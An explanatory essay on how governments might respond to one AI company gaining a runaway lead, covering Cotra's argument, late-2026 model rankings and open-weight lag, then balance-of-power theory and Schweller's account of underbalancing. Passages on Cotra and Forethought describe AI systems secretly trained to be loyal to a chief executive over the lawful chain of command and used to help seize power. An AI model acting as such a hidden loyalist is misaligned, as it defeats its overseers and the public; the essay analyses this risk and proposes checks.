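# Government responses to one company's lead in advanced AI

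## What is at issue when one company leads in advanced AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, a status it may lose within months. Three American companies make most of the leading models of 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. Private money drives this work, whereas public money drove the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The ratio is about thirty to one, though including military research would narrow it. The companies also understand the models they are building better than regulators do, so a government may learn late of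 a jump in capability.

A capability lead is the gap between one company's best AI system and the best system anyone else has, whether or not either is on sale. In April 2026, a comparison of only the products on sale would have missed Anthropic's best system, Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. OpenAI then put GPT-5.5 on general release, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described it as nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack.

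A lead in advanced AI differs from a large market share. Market share is based on sales, which a government can count. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and competition law developed around abuses of that kind of position. But a company can have a lead without selling anything, by using its best model for its own research or software, and nobody outside need know. Companies are still small beside states when judged by income. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, while the largest national share is just under a quarter. But income would be a poor guide to a company's strength if it could run millions of superhuman AI systems in parallel on weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. Forethought is concerned that a few executives or officials might have exclusive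 use of such systems.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has turned this concern into an argument about companies and states on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The argument starts with defence. Cotra expects that people will need AI to defend against others who have it, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and patch flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too quick and subtle for people to catch, police forces may need it against intelligent drones, and armies would come to depend on it for protection from everyone else's AI.

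So far this is only a reason to buy good AI, which several companies sell, as Cotra acknowledges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Cotra argued that an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research, may be near. If that happens, AI will improve more each month than it does now, and a company a few months ahead at the start may soon have systems far more powerful than anyone else's.

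Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and each makes one unit of progress a month, so the gap is three units. A then builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. B, being three months behind, needs three more months to build an equivalent model. In that time A covers thirty units and B covers three, so the gap grows to thirty units, or two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If B then also works ten times faster, the gap stays at thirty units.

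The new gap equals the old lead multiplied by the speed-up. If the speed-up is twofold, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November 2026, a three-month lead becomes six months' worth of progress, which is uncomfortable but not overwhelming. A tenfold speed-up is speculative, but Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

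In the example, B is three months behind A at both the beginning and the end, so measuring the lead only in months would show no change. The result also depends on B being unable to use A's model. If A sold the model from the first day, both companies would speed up together, the gap would stay at three units, and B could cover that distance in about nine days.

The example also leaves out much that might slow A down. Research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so ideas produced faster may have to wait for both. The acceleration would probably be gradual, in which case B would get some of it before A had all of it. Rivals can also learn from a leader's products by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but only if the leader lets outsiders use the model. Cotra claims only that there is "a good chance" of a runaway lead if the loop runs fast.

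In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that the automation of AI research was close and that companies were racing towards it faster than they could handle. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*. The signatories have seen more than outsiders have, but the letter gives their judgement of what is coming and includes no measurement of how much automation will speed up AI research.

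If the lead keeps growing, Cotra sees two ways in which the company could become a danger to the state. It might sell its AI to the government, and the police and armed forces would then depend on one supplier for protection, including protection from that supplier's own systems. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command, the effect would be like staffing the government with foreign double agents. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use their labour to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Both dangers could arise with the AI under human control, if the wrong people control it.

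One remedy would be to keep several companies equally advanced. Cotra doubts this remedy, because a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe and because nobody knows how to keep companies even. Cotra prefers two rules. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, as in the example where B catches up in nine days. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside party would have to check compliance with both rules.

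### The frontier at the end of 2026

No company is far ahead at present, at least among the models that outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models on a combined index of tests, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first in September. On 28 October it announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place. Within weeks Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's model with a score of 65, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place. Three companies therefore held or shared first place in one autumn. Scores were just as close on a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave late-October scores of 169 for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 166 for Google's best.

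Which company is ahead also depends on the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work. Anthropic's results, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), show Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on a test of office automation. These figures come from vendors, but a vendor has little reason to make up a result in which its own model loses.

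Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail those of the three companies. A leader cannot withdraw them, so a government cut off by every American company would still have the models it had downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

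Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over 2026. In cybersecurity, the field of most immediate concern to governments, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in October. Tests with public questions also tend to understate the lag of open models, since developers can tune for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight in its index to private questions or hidden answers, and gave more weight to long practical tasks. With these changes, the leader's margin over the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

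Using a model also takes suitable hardware, not just its weights. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists a configuration with 64 or more specialised chips for running it. Most private users could not meet that requirement, though a ministry of defence could.

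The rotation at the top and the short open-weight lag are good evidence that no company could dictate terms today by withholding a product. They are weaker evidence about Cotra's argument, which starts from close competition and concerns what happens to it when research speeds up. A lag measured in days cannot settle that question, for the reason given in the worked example. Mowshowitz made the same point about real models in July, in *On Kimi K3*, judging that open models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". These comparisons also all leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka acknowledges that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the true lead is longer than the published one by an amount that only the companies know.

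### What a government could do, and to what end

A government that takes the problem seriously can respond in ways that range from very mild to drastic. It can do nothing, trusting that rivals will keep closing the gap within months. It can require a company to disclose what its best internal systems can do. It can grant or withhold contracts to change the terms on which a company sells. It can delay a model's release or restrict it to approved customers. It can use antitrust law to block mergers, forbid conduct that shuts out competitors, or break a company up. Finally, it can take ownership of all or part of the company.

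The stronger measures carry risks. Segal warns that if Washington oversteps or politicises its relations with the AI companies, it could slow innovation and lead foreign partners to distrust American technology.

Which response makes sense depends on what the government wants, and public debate often conflates three aims. One is to limit the company's power, so that no private body can defy or coerce the state. Another is to secure use of the technology, so that the army, the civil service and the economy benefit from it as much as possible. The third is to prevent misuse, so that criminals and hostile states cannot use the company's products to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws part of this distinction. It defines misuse as deliberate harm by people who use an AI system, and lists the concentration of power separately, as something that can arise without any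 single system behaving badly.

The distinction matters in practice because a measure that serves one aim may do nothing for another. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials began approving access customer by customer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, attributes the decision to fears about cyberattacks. This attempt to prevent misuse did not reduce OpenAI's lead, because the company kept the model. While the restriction lasted, most others could not use OpenAI's best system. By contrast, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons was mainly about securing use of the technology.

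These aims sometimes conflict. Open-weight models weaken a leader's hold because others can run them without its permission, but for the same reason nobody can recall them or keep their safeguards in place. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, refers to "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use internally carries a similar risk, because a model that can protect an army from attack may also be able to carry one out. Securing use can also conflict with limiting power. A ministry that builds its work around a single company's model gets more out of the technology, but the company could then threaten to cut off its access.

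## How reliably do states balance against a rising power?

Balance-of-power theory, the most developed theory of how governments respond to growing power, concerns the power of other states. It holds that when one state becomes strong enough to dominate its neighbours, the others will act to offset its strength. European governments did this, sometimes late, against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Until about twenty years ago, scholars had hardly tested the theory outside modern Europe.

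### From anarchy to balance

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from two premises. The first is that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another, a condition theorists call anarchy. The second is that states want above all to survive, since they can pursue no other goal if they don't. A state therefore cannot rely on another's promise not to attack. When a neighbour grows stronger, the state cannot know how that neighbour's present or future leaders will use their strength, so the safe course is to offset it. A balance can form this way even if no state wants one for its own sake. Waltz compared the process to a market, in which firms that care only about profit drive prices down without meaning to.

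States can balance against a rising power in two ways. Internal balancing means building up their own strength, for instance by raising more troops or copying the leader's weapons and methods. External balancing means forming alliances. Suppose four states have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15. The strongest can defeat any one of the others, but together the other three have 60. If the strongest conquers the weakest and absorbs its strength, it will have 55 against the remaining two states' 45, and an alliance will come too late. The three weaker states therefore have good reason to combine early.

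Waltz wrote in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth quote both remarks in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) as the claim to test. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states respond to threat rather than to power alone. Threat also depends on nearness, offensive capability and perceived intent. This explains why Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union by most measures. The Soviet Union was closer to them, had a large army suited to invasion, and seemed hostile. But perceived intent is hard to measure. If a historian uses a state's decision to join an alliance as evidence that it felt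 threatened, the same decision can't also be evidence for Walt's theory.

The two versions can also classify the same alliance in opposite ways. A state that joins the strongest power for protection against a dangerous neighbour is balancing in Walt's sense. Kaufman and colleagues call this bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger power, because it does nothing to stop that power from dominating everyone.

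### Why states leave the work to others

In the example of the four states, the weakest could stay out of the alliance and be just as safe, because the other two would still outweigh the leader by 45 to 40. But the state with a strength of 20 can reason the same way, and if both stay out, the state with 25 faces the leader's 40 alone. Leaving others to check a threat is called buck-passing, and it is more tempting for distant states. Kaufman and colleagues explain that the leader's neighbours have to defend themselves anyway, whereas a remote state must pay to send its forces abroad.

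Alliances can also drag their members into wars. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) compares this failure with the opposite one, in which states leave others to resist a threat. Before 1914, European leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage in war, so an ally left to fight alone might fall within weeks. Germany therefore followed Austria-Hungary into war, and France followed Russia, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. By the 1930s, after years of trench warfare, leaders believed that the defender had the advantage. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each expected that others could hold Germany back for a long time, and tried to leave the fighting to them. On this account, leaders' beliefs about how a war would go can produce too much resistance or too little, even where the distribution of power is similar.

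A rising state can make buck-passing more likely by offering its rivals rewards for standing aside. Between 656 and 221 BC, China was divided into territorial states that fought, formed alliances and built bureaucracies, much as European states did two thousand years later. Europe stayed divided, but the Chinese state of Qin conquered all its rivals. Part of Hui's (2005) explanation for the difference is that an ambitious state can divide its opponents by buying off members of a coalition or bribing officials inside an enemy state.

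Balancing also faces more ordinary obstacles. Governments may disagree about which state is the real danger, and opposing the old leader may help a new one rise. Reforms that would strengthen a state usually hurt someone powerful within it. Randall Schweller's explanation of failed balancing is based on such internal divisions.

These additions make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative vs. Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) objected that scholars in Waltz's tradition kept adding propositions to explain away the theory's failures. If an alliance against the strongest state confirms the theory, and the lack of one shows only that states passed the buck, no outcome could count against it. A fair test requires deciding beforehand what counts as balancing.

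### The record outside Europe

Waltz's claim covers all of history, but the theory grew out of modern European history, so European cases cannot show that it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies from other places and periods. These include the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

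The researchers looked at both the outcome and the process. They counted a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as unbalanced if one state dominated. They counted actions such as alliances, military build-ups and imitation of the leader's methods as balancing only if the aim was to check a state that might dominate the whole system. Including the process made the theory easier to support. One state came to dominate in case after case, so a test of outcomes alone would have refuted Waltz's claim. The researchers also wanted to know whether other states had at least tried to prevent this.

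Some states had tried to balance, but often too slowly or with too little support. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their findings were inconsistent with any general tendency towards balance. The book by Kaufman and colleagues covers a larger sample of more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, a total that presumably adds together the lifespans of separate systems, since the earliest states are less than 7,500 years old. Oxford University Press (2019) summarises the book as finding that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and that Europe was exceptional in never falling under a single power.

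These results do not transfer neatly to the present. In farming societies, wealth came mostly from land, so each conquest helped to pay for the next. Scholars disagree about whether this is still true. If it is not, one state would find it harder to dominate now than ancient history suggests. But balancing may also be less reliable than European history suggests, because Russia and later the United States entered the European contest from its edges and opposed the strongest state.

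In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and found strong grounds to reject the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics, though a weaker version of the theory might survive. In the accompanying blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon explained that this version separates what states do from the result that Waltz predicted. On this view, states may often try to offset a stronger power but may not succeed.

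How often states try to balance against a rising power depends on what counts as balancing. Parent and Rosato (2015) found in *Balancing in Neorealism* that over the past two centuries great powers, the strongest few states of their time, usually avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. If arming counts, balancing has been routine, and a study that counts only alliances will miss most of it. But states also arm to conquer or to keep order at home, so an arms build-up is weaker evidence of a government's intent to check a particular rival than an alliance is.

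### American power and soft balancing

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had a greater military lead than any other state in modern history. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, describes American forces as ten times as powerful as anyone else's. American defence spending was close to half the world total, and the part spent on research and development equalled 80% of China's entire defence budget. The theory implied that the other great powers would unite against such a state, but they formed no military alliance to do so. Christopher Layne acknowledged in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that new great powers had not yet emerged, but argued that American dominance would not last.

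Waltz (2000) also still expected a new balance to form one day, but argued that no one could tell from the theory when. China's military build-up since then fits this forecast fairly well. But a prediction without a date is of little use to a government that has to decide what to do within a few years.

Other scholars argued that states were already resisting by milder means. In separate 2005 articles, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul called this soft balancing, which means using diplomacy, international institutions and law to constrain the strongest state without confronting it militarily. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the war. They could not prevent the invasion, but the lack of a resolution made it harder for other governments to take part.

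Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied in the same year that soft balancing was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction", a phrase that Kaufman and colleagues quote with some sympathy. A government might oppose a war because its voters dislike it, because it has contracts with the country under attack, or because it thinks the war foolish. None of these motives concerns American power. If the government would have objected to the same policy from a much weaker state, the dispute was about the policy. We can rarely be sure from the historical record whether it would have, because weaker states seldom attempt such policies. I think Lieber and Alexander's objection therefore succeeds against most of the supposed cases, but not against the concept itself.

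Layne suggested another category, leash-slipping, in which a state that does not fear attack by the strongest power still builds up its own forces so that it can conduct an independent foreign policy. An ally might behave this way if it trusts that power with its safety but does not want to depend on it for everything.

### Why rich sea powers met less resistance

The lack of an alliance against the United States is less surprising given the history of earlier naval powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared two contests over the last five centuries: the struggle among armies for control of Europe and the worldwide competition among naval and trading powers. The Netherlands led the naval and trading competition in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States more recently. For each contest, they measured how concentrated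 power was and examined whether the other great powers balanced against the leader, which in this test meant joining a coalition against it.

European great powers often formed coalitions against the leading land power. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that they did so systematically only when that power came close to dominating the continent. At sea, by contrast, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than they allied against it.

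Levy and Thompson's preferred explanation is that sea powers threaten other states less than land powers do. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), they point out that a large army can cross a border, occupy territory and depose a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army, and it builds its navy mainly to protect and expand trade. Other states may resent its control of distant markets or its trading terms, but they fear invasion far more. They may also gain from its leadership by sharing in the trade it protects or enlisting its help against a neighbour. In Walt's terms, Britain had great power but posed little threat of invasion to the larger continental states.

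Another possible explanation is that other states disliked British dominance but could not afford to challenge it. A navy needs dockyards, expensive ships and trained crews before it can fight. *Sea Power*, a study with data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval strength to these high fixed costs. Cost alone does not explain why other states failed to pool their fleets, which would have been cheaper than each matching Britain's. But a state that sees no hope of competing may join the leader, so the alliance record cannot fully distinguish states that did not fear Britain from those that could not afford to oppose it.

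Counting coalitions also leaves out states that responded alone. In 1898 Germany began a large battleship-building programme with Britain's fleet in mind, which was internal balancing against the leading sea power. Sea powers had more to fear from one another than land powers had from them. The Dutch and the English, for example, fought three wars between 1652 and 1674. Naval leaders therefore did meet resistance, though seldom from a broad alliance of great powers.

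Levy and Thompson warn that these patterns probably do not extend to other systems of states. The evidence also concerns how great powers treated one another. Britain and the Netherlands respected the territory of strong European states far more than that of weaker societies in Asia, where both built empires. The history therefore supports only a limited finding about commercial power, that great powers have often tolerated a state that grew rich and controlled the main trade routes, so long as it did not threaten to take their territory. A company's position also differs from a state's because it operates under a government's law. But even among states, tolerance of a commercial leader depended on what else it could do with its strength. A trading power able to coerce its partners inside their own countries would have posed the kind of threat Walt described.

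## Why do some states fail to respond to a threat they can see?

Distance, cost and the hope that someone else will act can all lead a sensible government to leave a strong state alone. They do less to explain France's behavior in the 1930s. France shared a border with Germany, had lost more than a million soldiers fighting it between 1914 and 1918, and still failed to build an alliance strong enough to deter Hitler. The political scientist Randall Schweller looked for the causes of such failures inside the threatened country, in the article *Unanswered Threats* (2004) and a 2006 book of the same title.

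Balance-of-power theory treats a state much like a single person who sees a danger and responds. Schweller objects that politicians decide whether to arm, form alliances or go to war, and must consider domestic rivals and voters as well as foreign armies. This approach, which scholars call neoclassical realism, keeps Waltz's idea that the distribution of power puts pressure on states, but adds that domestic politics affects how each state responds.

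### What counts as underbalancing

Schweller defines underbalancing as a situation in which a state "does not balance or does so inefficiently" against "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and its own efforts "are essential to deter or defeat it" (quoted in R. McKay Stangler's *Review* of Schweller's book, E-International Relations, 2012). The definition covers governments that never notice the danger, those that notice and choose not to react, and those that do too little.

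Appeasement means making concessions in the hope of satisfying a rival. It can settle a dispute if the rival has limited aims, so it counts as underbalancing only if no concession would have been enough.

Buck-passing also counts as underbalancing only in some circumstances. In the earlier example of four states, the weakest could safely stay out of the alliance as long as the second- and third-strongest joined. But if the third-strongest also stays out, the second-strongest needs the weakest state's help even to match the leader. The weakest state is then underbalancing, although its own behaviour has not changed.

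A government may also have good reason to wait. It may be unsure what the rival wants, or it may be rearming and expect to be stronger in two years. Acting too soon has risks too. Schweller warns that treating a harmless state as an aggressor, which he calls overbalancing, can turn a rival with limited aims into a real enemy.

### Willingness and ability

Schweller identifies four features of a country's politics that affect how it responds. Elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect whether leaders are willing to act, while social cohesion and government vulnerability affect whether they can raise the money and soldiers to do so.

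Elite consensus is agreement among a state's leaders on whether a threat exists, how serious it is and what to do about it. Ministers may all regard a neighbour as hostile and still lack consensus because some want to arm, others to find allies and others to negotiate.

Elite cohesion is the degree to which the leadership is free of lasting internal splits, for instance over party, religion or ideology. Leaders can be cohesive without agreeing about a particular foreign threat, or agree about it while deeply divided on other matters. But when the leadership has split into camps, each camp tends to judge a defence policy partly by what it would do for the others. Luke Herrington, in another review of the book (*Unanswered Threats*, E-International Relations, 2012), notes that government departments with different goals can also divide a leadership. In the worst case, some leaders may work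 with the foreign enemy to gain an advantage at home.

Social cohesion is the strength of people's ties to one another and to their society's institutions. Where those ties are weak, people are less willing to pay higher taxes or serve in the army. Government vulnerability is the risk that a government or regime will lose office or authority if it demands such sacrifices. An elected government may fear losing the next election, while a dictator may fear that a larger army will carry out a coup.

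A state's wealth is a poor measure of what it can use against a rival. Suppose one country has an output of 100, and its government can spend 10% of that on defence without provoking a revolt. Its neighbour has an output of only 60, but its government is secure and can spend 25%. The poorer country has 15 to spend on its army, while the richer one has 10.

### How the variables combine

Schweller arranges the four variables into five causal schemes, each tracing a different route from a foreign threat to a weak response. One starts with a divided society. Citizens who distrust one another are reluctant to pay for a common defence, so a government that asks them to risks losing office. Other politicians then have more to gain from attacking the weakened government than from helping it, which deepens the splits among leaders. Leaders competing for power cannot agree on how to meet the threat,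 or can agree only on a policy that requires little sacrifice. The country arms too slowly or fails to secure allies, even if most of its leaders see the danger.

This sequence can stop at any point. A government with a large majority may be able to impose conscription on a divided society, and party leaders who dislike one another may form a coalition for the length of the crisis.

In the third scheme, a divided society and a vulnerable government together put the state at risk of falling apart. Leaders worried about secession or civil war have little attention or money to spare for a foreign rival. Schweller applies this scheme to Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s.

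States without open division can also fail to respond. Schweller attributes Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion of 1941 partly to wishful thinking, since leaders who badly want to avoid a war tend to read the evidence as a sign that war is unlikely. By then, Stalin had killed or silenced almost every rival. A leadership in which nobody dares to disagree may be cohesive, but it is less likely to correct such a mistake.

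### France between the wars

Of the countries Schweller discusses, France best fits the route that begins with a divided society. The French disagreed about class, religion and whether the republic should survive. In February 1934, right-wing leagues rioted near the parliament in Paris and brought down the government. Two years later the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radicals, won a general election, and workers occupied factories across the country.

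French governments were correspondingly weak. Herrington counts thirty-five changes of prime minister and a further twenty-four changes of ministry. In March 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland, a border region that Germany had agreed to keep free of soldiers, France had a caretaker government and was weeks away from an election. The generals advised that a forceful response would require a general mobilisation, and the government did no more than protest.

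The leadership had also split over what Hitler wanted and how to respond. Herrington describes Schweller's three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was only posturing. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop German expansion. Pessimists agreed with the realists about the danger, but were willing to let Germany have Eastern Europe if that kept the peace in the West. Only the optimists misjudged Hitler's aims, so better intelligence about Germany would not have settled the argument between the other two camps.

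French foreign policy combined parts of each view. France had alliances with Poland and Czechoslovakia, which could help only if the French army was ready to attack Germany from the west when Germany attacked its allies in the east. But the army built fortifications along the French border and planned for a defensive war. In 1935 France signed a pact with the Soviet Union, which much of the French right opposed, and the two governments never agreed on how their armies would cooperate. At Munich in 1938 France joined Britain in letting Germany take the Czechoslovak borderlands. Schweller concludes that divisions among leaders had left France "politically incapable of choosing sides" and of building a reliable system of alliances.

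The military record is less clear. In September 1936 the Popular Front approved a four-year arms programme of 14 billion francs, more than the generals had requested, although many Socialists had long opposed military spending. Édouard Daladier's government broke a general strike in November 1938 and increased arms production further. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) argues that France and its allies had the stronger forces in 1940, and lost because they misjudged where Germany would attack. If May is right, the defeat is poor evidence that France had underbalanced, and the failure to build a working alliance in time is better evidence.

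Even that failure may have had another cause, France's dependence on Britain. Germany had about 25 million more people than France, so the French could hardly risk a war without Britain, and Britain did not commit to sending a large army to the continent until early 1939. Even a united French leadership might therefore have waited for the British. If this dependence was the main cause, French policy should have hardened when British policy did, and it did so in the spring of 1939. But by then Daladier had also gained much firmer control at home, so the timing does not show which change mattered more.

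### Britain, an earlier France, and Paraguay

Schweller uses Britain, which was less divided than France, to show that a fairly cohesive country can also respond badly. British leaders in the 1930s put stability at home ahead of security abroad. After the Depression, voters wanted social spending and had little enthusiasm for rearmament. The government avoided alliances on the continent and spent its limited defence money on aircraft and anti-aircraft guns, which could protect British cities but could not stop Germany from taking over its neighbours. Once most leaders agreed that Germany was dangerous, they still disagreed about how to respond. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, preferred to negotiate, while Winston Churchill wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

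Britain is also the case where underbalancing is hardest to distinguish from a decision to wait. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), argue from government documents that British ministers expected trouble with Germany and made concessions partly to gain time to rearm. The fighters and radar stations Britain built in those years helped defeat the German air force in 1940. But Germany also used the time to arm, and acquired Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories without a fight. Whether Britain underbalanced depends largely on which side gained more from the delay, and historians still disagree about that.

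The study of France from 1877 to 1913 is the best-designed test in the book, because the country and its main rival stay the same while domestic politics changes. Before 1898, Schweller finds at least six factions among French leaders, including royalists and republicans, supporters and opponents of the Catholic Church, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans were reluctant to spend more on the army because they feared a stronger army would help the royalists and the Church regain power. After 1898, those two groups lost their influence, colonial expansion slowed and the economy grew quickly. The government could then raise more money for defence without endangering itself, and France balanced against Germany more effectively.

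The dates do not fit this account well. France completed its most important act of balancing, a military alliance with Russia, in January 1894, when its leaders were supposedly too divided to act. The year 1898 was also one of the most divided in modern French history because of the Dreyfus affair, a quarrel over a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason. Parliament did not separate Church and state until 1905. French policy may also have improved because better allies became available. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, which left Russia free to join France, and later built a battle fleet that alarmed Britain.

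The last case, the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870), is from outside Europe. Paraguay was small but united and heavily armed under its ruler, Francisco Solano López. Brazil and Argentina were much larger but divided, and did little to check it. Schweller argues that their weakness tempted López to expand. López believed that Argentina was still as divided as it had been in the 1850s, and invaded it in 1865. Argentina then joined Brazil and Uruguay in an alliance that eventually destroyed Paraguay's army. Of the two reviewers, Stangler considers the chapter the book's weakest, and Herrington complains that it concentrates on Paraguay when the theory is about how Brazil and Argentina responded.

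### Explaining failure after the event

Underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Schweller admits that it is difficult to infer a state's intentions from its behaviour at the time, but still offers the theory as a tool for analysing events as they unfold. Stangler is not persuaded that it can be used this way. A minister in 1935 had to guess whether Hitler could be appeased, whereas a historian who knows that war came in 1939 can count every earlier concession as a failure.

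The number of variables adds to the difficulty. If a researcher classifies each of the four as strong or weak, fifteen of the sixteen possible combinations include at least one weakness. Schweller's schemes specify particular sequences, so he does not treat any single weakness as enough to explain a failure. But almost every country has quarrelling parties and some unhappy voters. Unless researchers decide beforehand how much division counts as fragmentation, they can nearly always find some after a state has responded badly.

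Critics have made similar complaints about neoclassical realism in general. In *Critique of the Foundations, Principles, and Explanatory Power of Neoclassical Realism*, Dehghani Firoozabadi and Khangolzade list internal inconsistency and unclear methods among these complaints, and conclude that adding factors such as perception and identity has made the theory's account of incomplete balancing less precise.

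More definite measures would help, and Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, propose two. A state is underbalancing if it neither increases the kinds of defence spending that would counter the threat nor takes military action against it. But these measures still leave room for judgement. Borges and colleagues treat Russia as underbalancing against the West in Ukraine until the full-scale invasion of 2022, even though Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and then supported armed separatists, both of which look like military action. They argue that Ukraine kept moving closer to the West and that Vladimir Putin seems to have concluded that the earlier measures had not been enough. On that reasoning, any policy that fails can count as underbalancing. The reasoning also requires accepting the invader's own description of the threat.

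Supporters of the approach can reply that they never meant to produce a simple law. According to Borges and colleagues, neoclassical realists would rather explain one case fully than find a pattern that holds loosely across many. That is a fair defence of a history of interwar France, but the approach is less useful for predicting what a government will do next, which requires knowing how much each variable matters.

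A better defence is that researchers can test parts of the theory without using the outcome as evidence. Cabinet minutes can show whether ministers rejected an arms programme because they feared losing office or because they thought it unnecessary. Researchers can also compare two states facing the same threat to see whether the more divided one does less, and look for divided states that balanced anyway. France in the early 1890s appears to be one.

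### Ideology as a rival explanation

Mark Haas, another political scientist, accepts that domestic politics matters but explains its effect differently. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), he argues that leaders judge a foreign state partly by its ideological distance, meaning how far its governing principles are from their own. They expect a state with very different principles to be hostile. They also fear that its success will encourage people at home who share those principles and want to overthrow the existing order.

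In the 1930s, politicians in the same country feared different enemies. Many British and French conservatives saw communism as a greater danger than Nazism, because it threatened private property and had organised supporters in their own countries. They therefore resisted an alliance with the Soviet Union, the only large power on Germany's eastern side. Socialists were more afraid of Nazi Germany and more willing to work with the Soviet government.

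Schweller argues that division itself prevents a country from acting. Haas's explanation depends on what the factions believe, so it predicts that policy will change when a different faction takes power. Unlike a general theory of division, it also explains why many on the French right preferred concessions to Germany by the later 1930s, although the right had favoured a hard line in the 1920s. In between, France had signed its pact with the Soviet Union and the Popular Front had come to power with Communist support. A war against Germany alongside the Soviet Union had begun to look likely to benefit communists.

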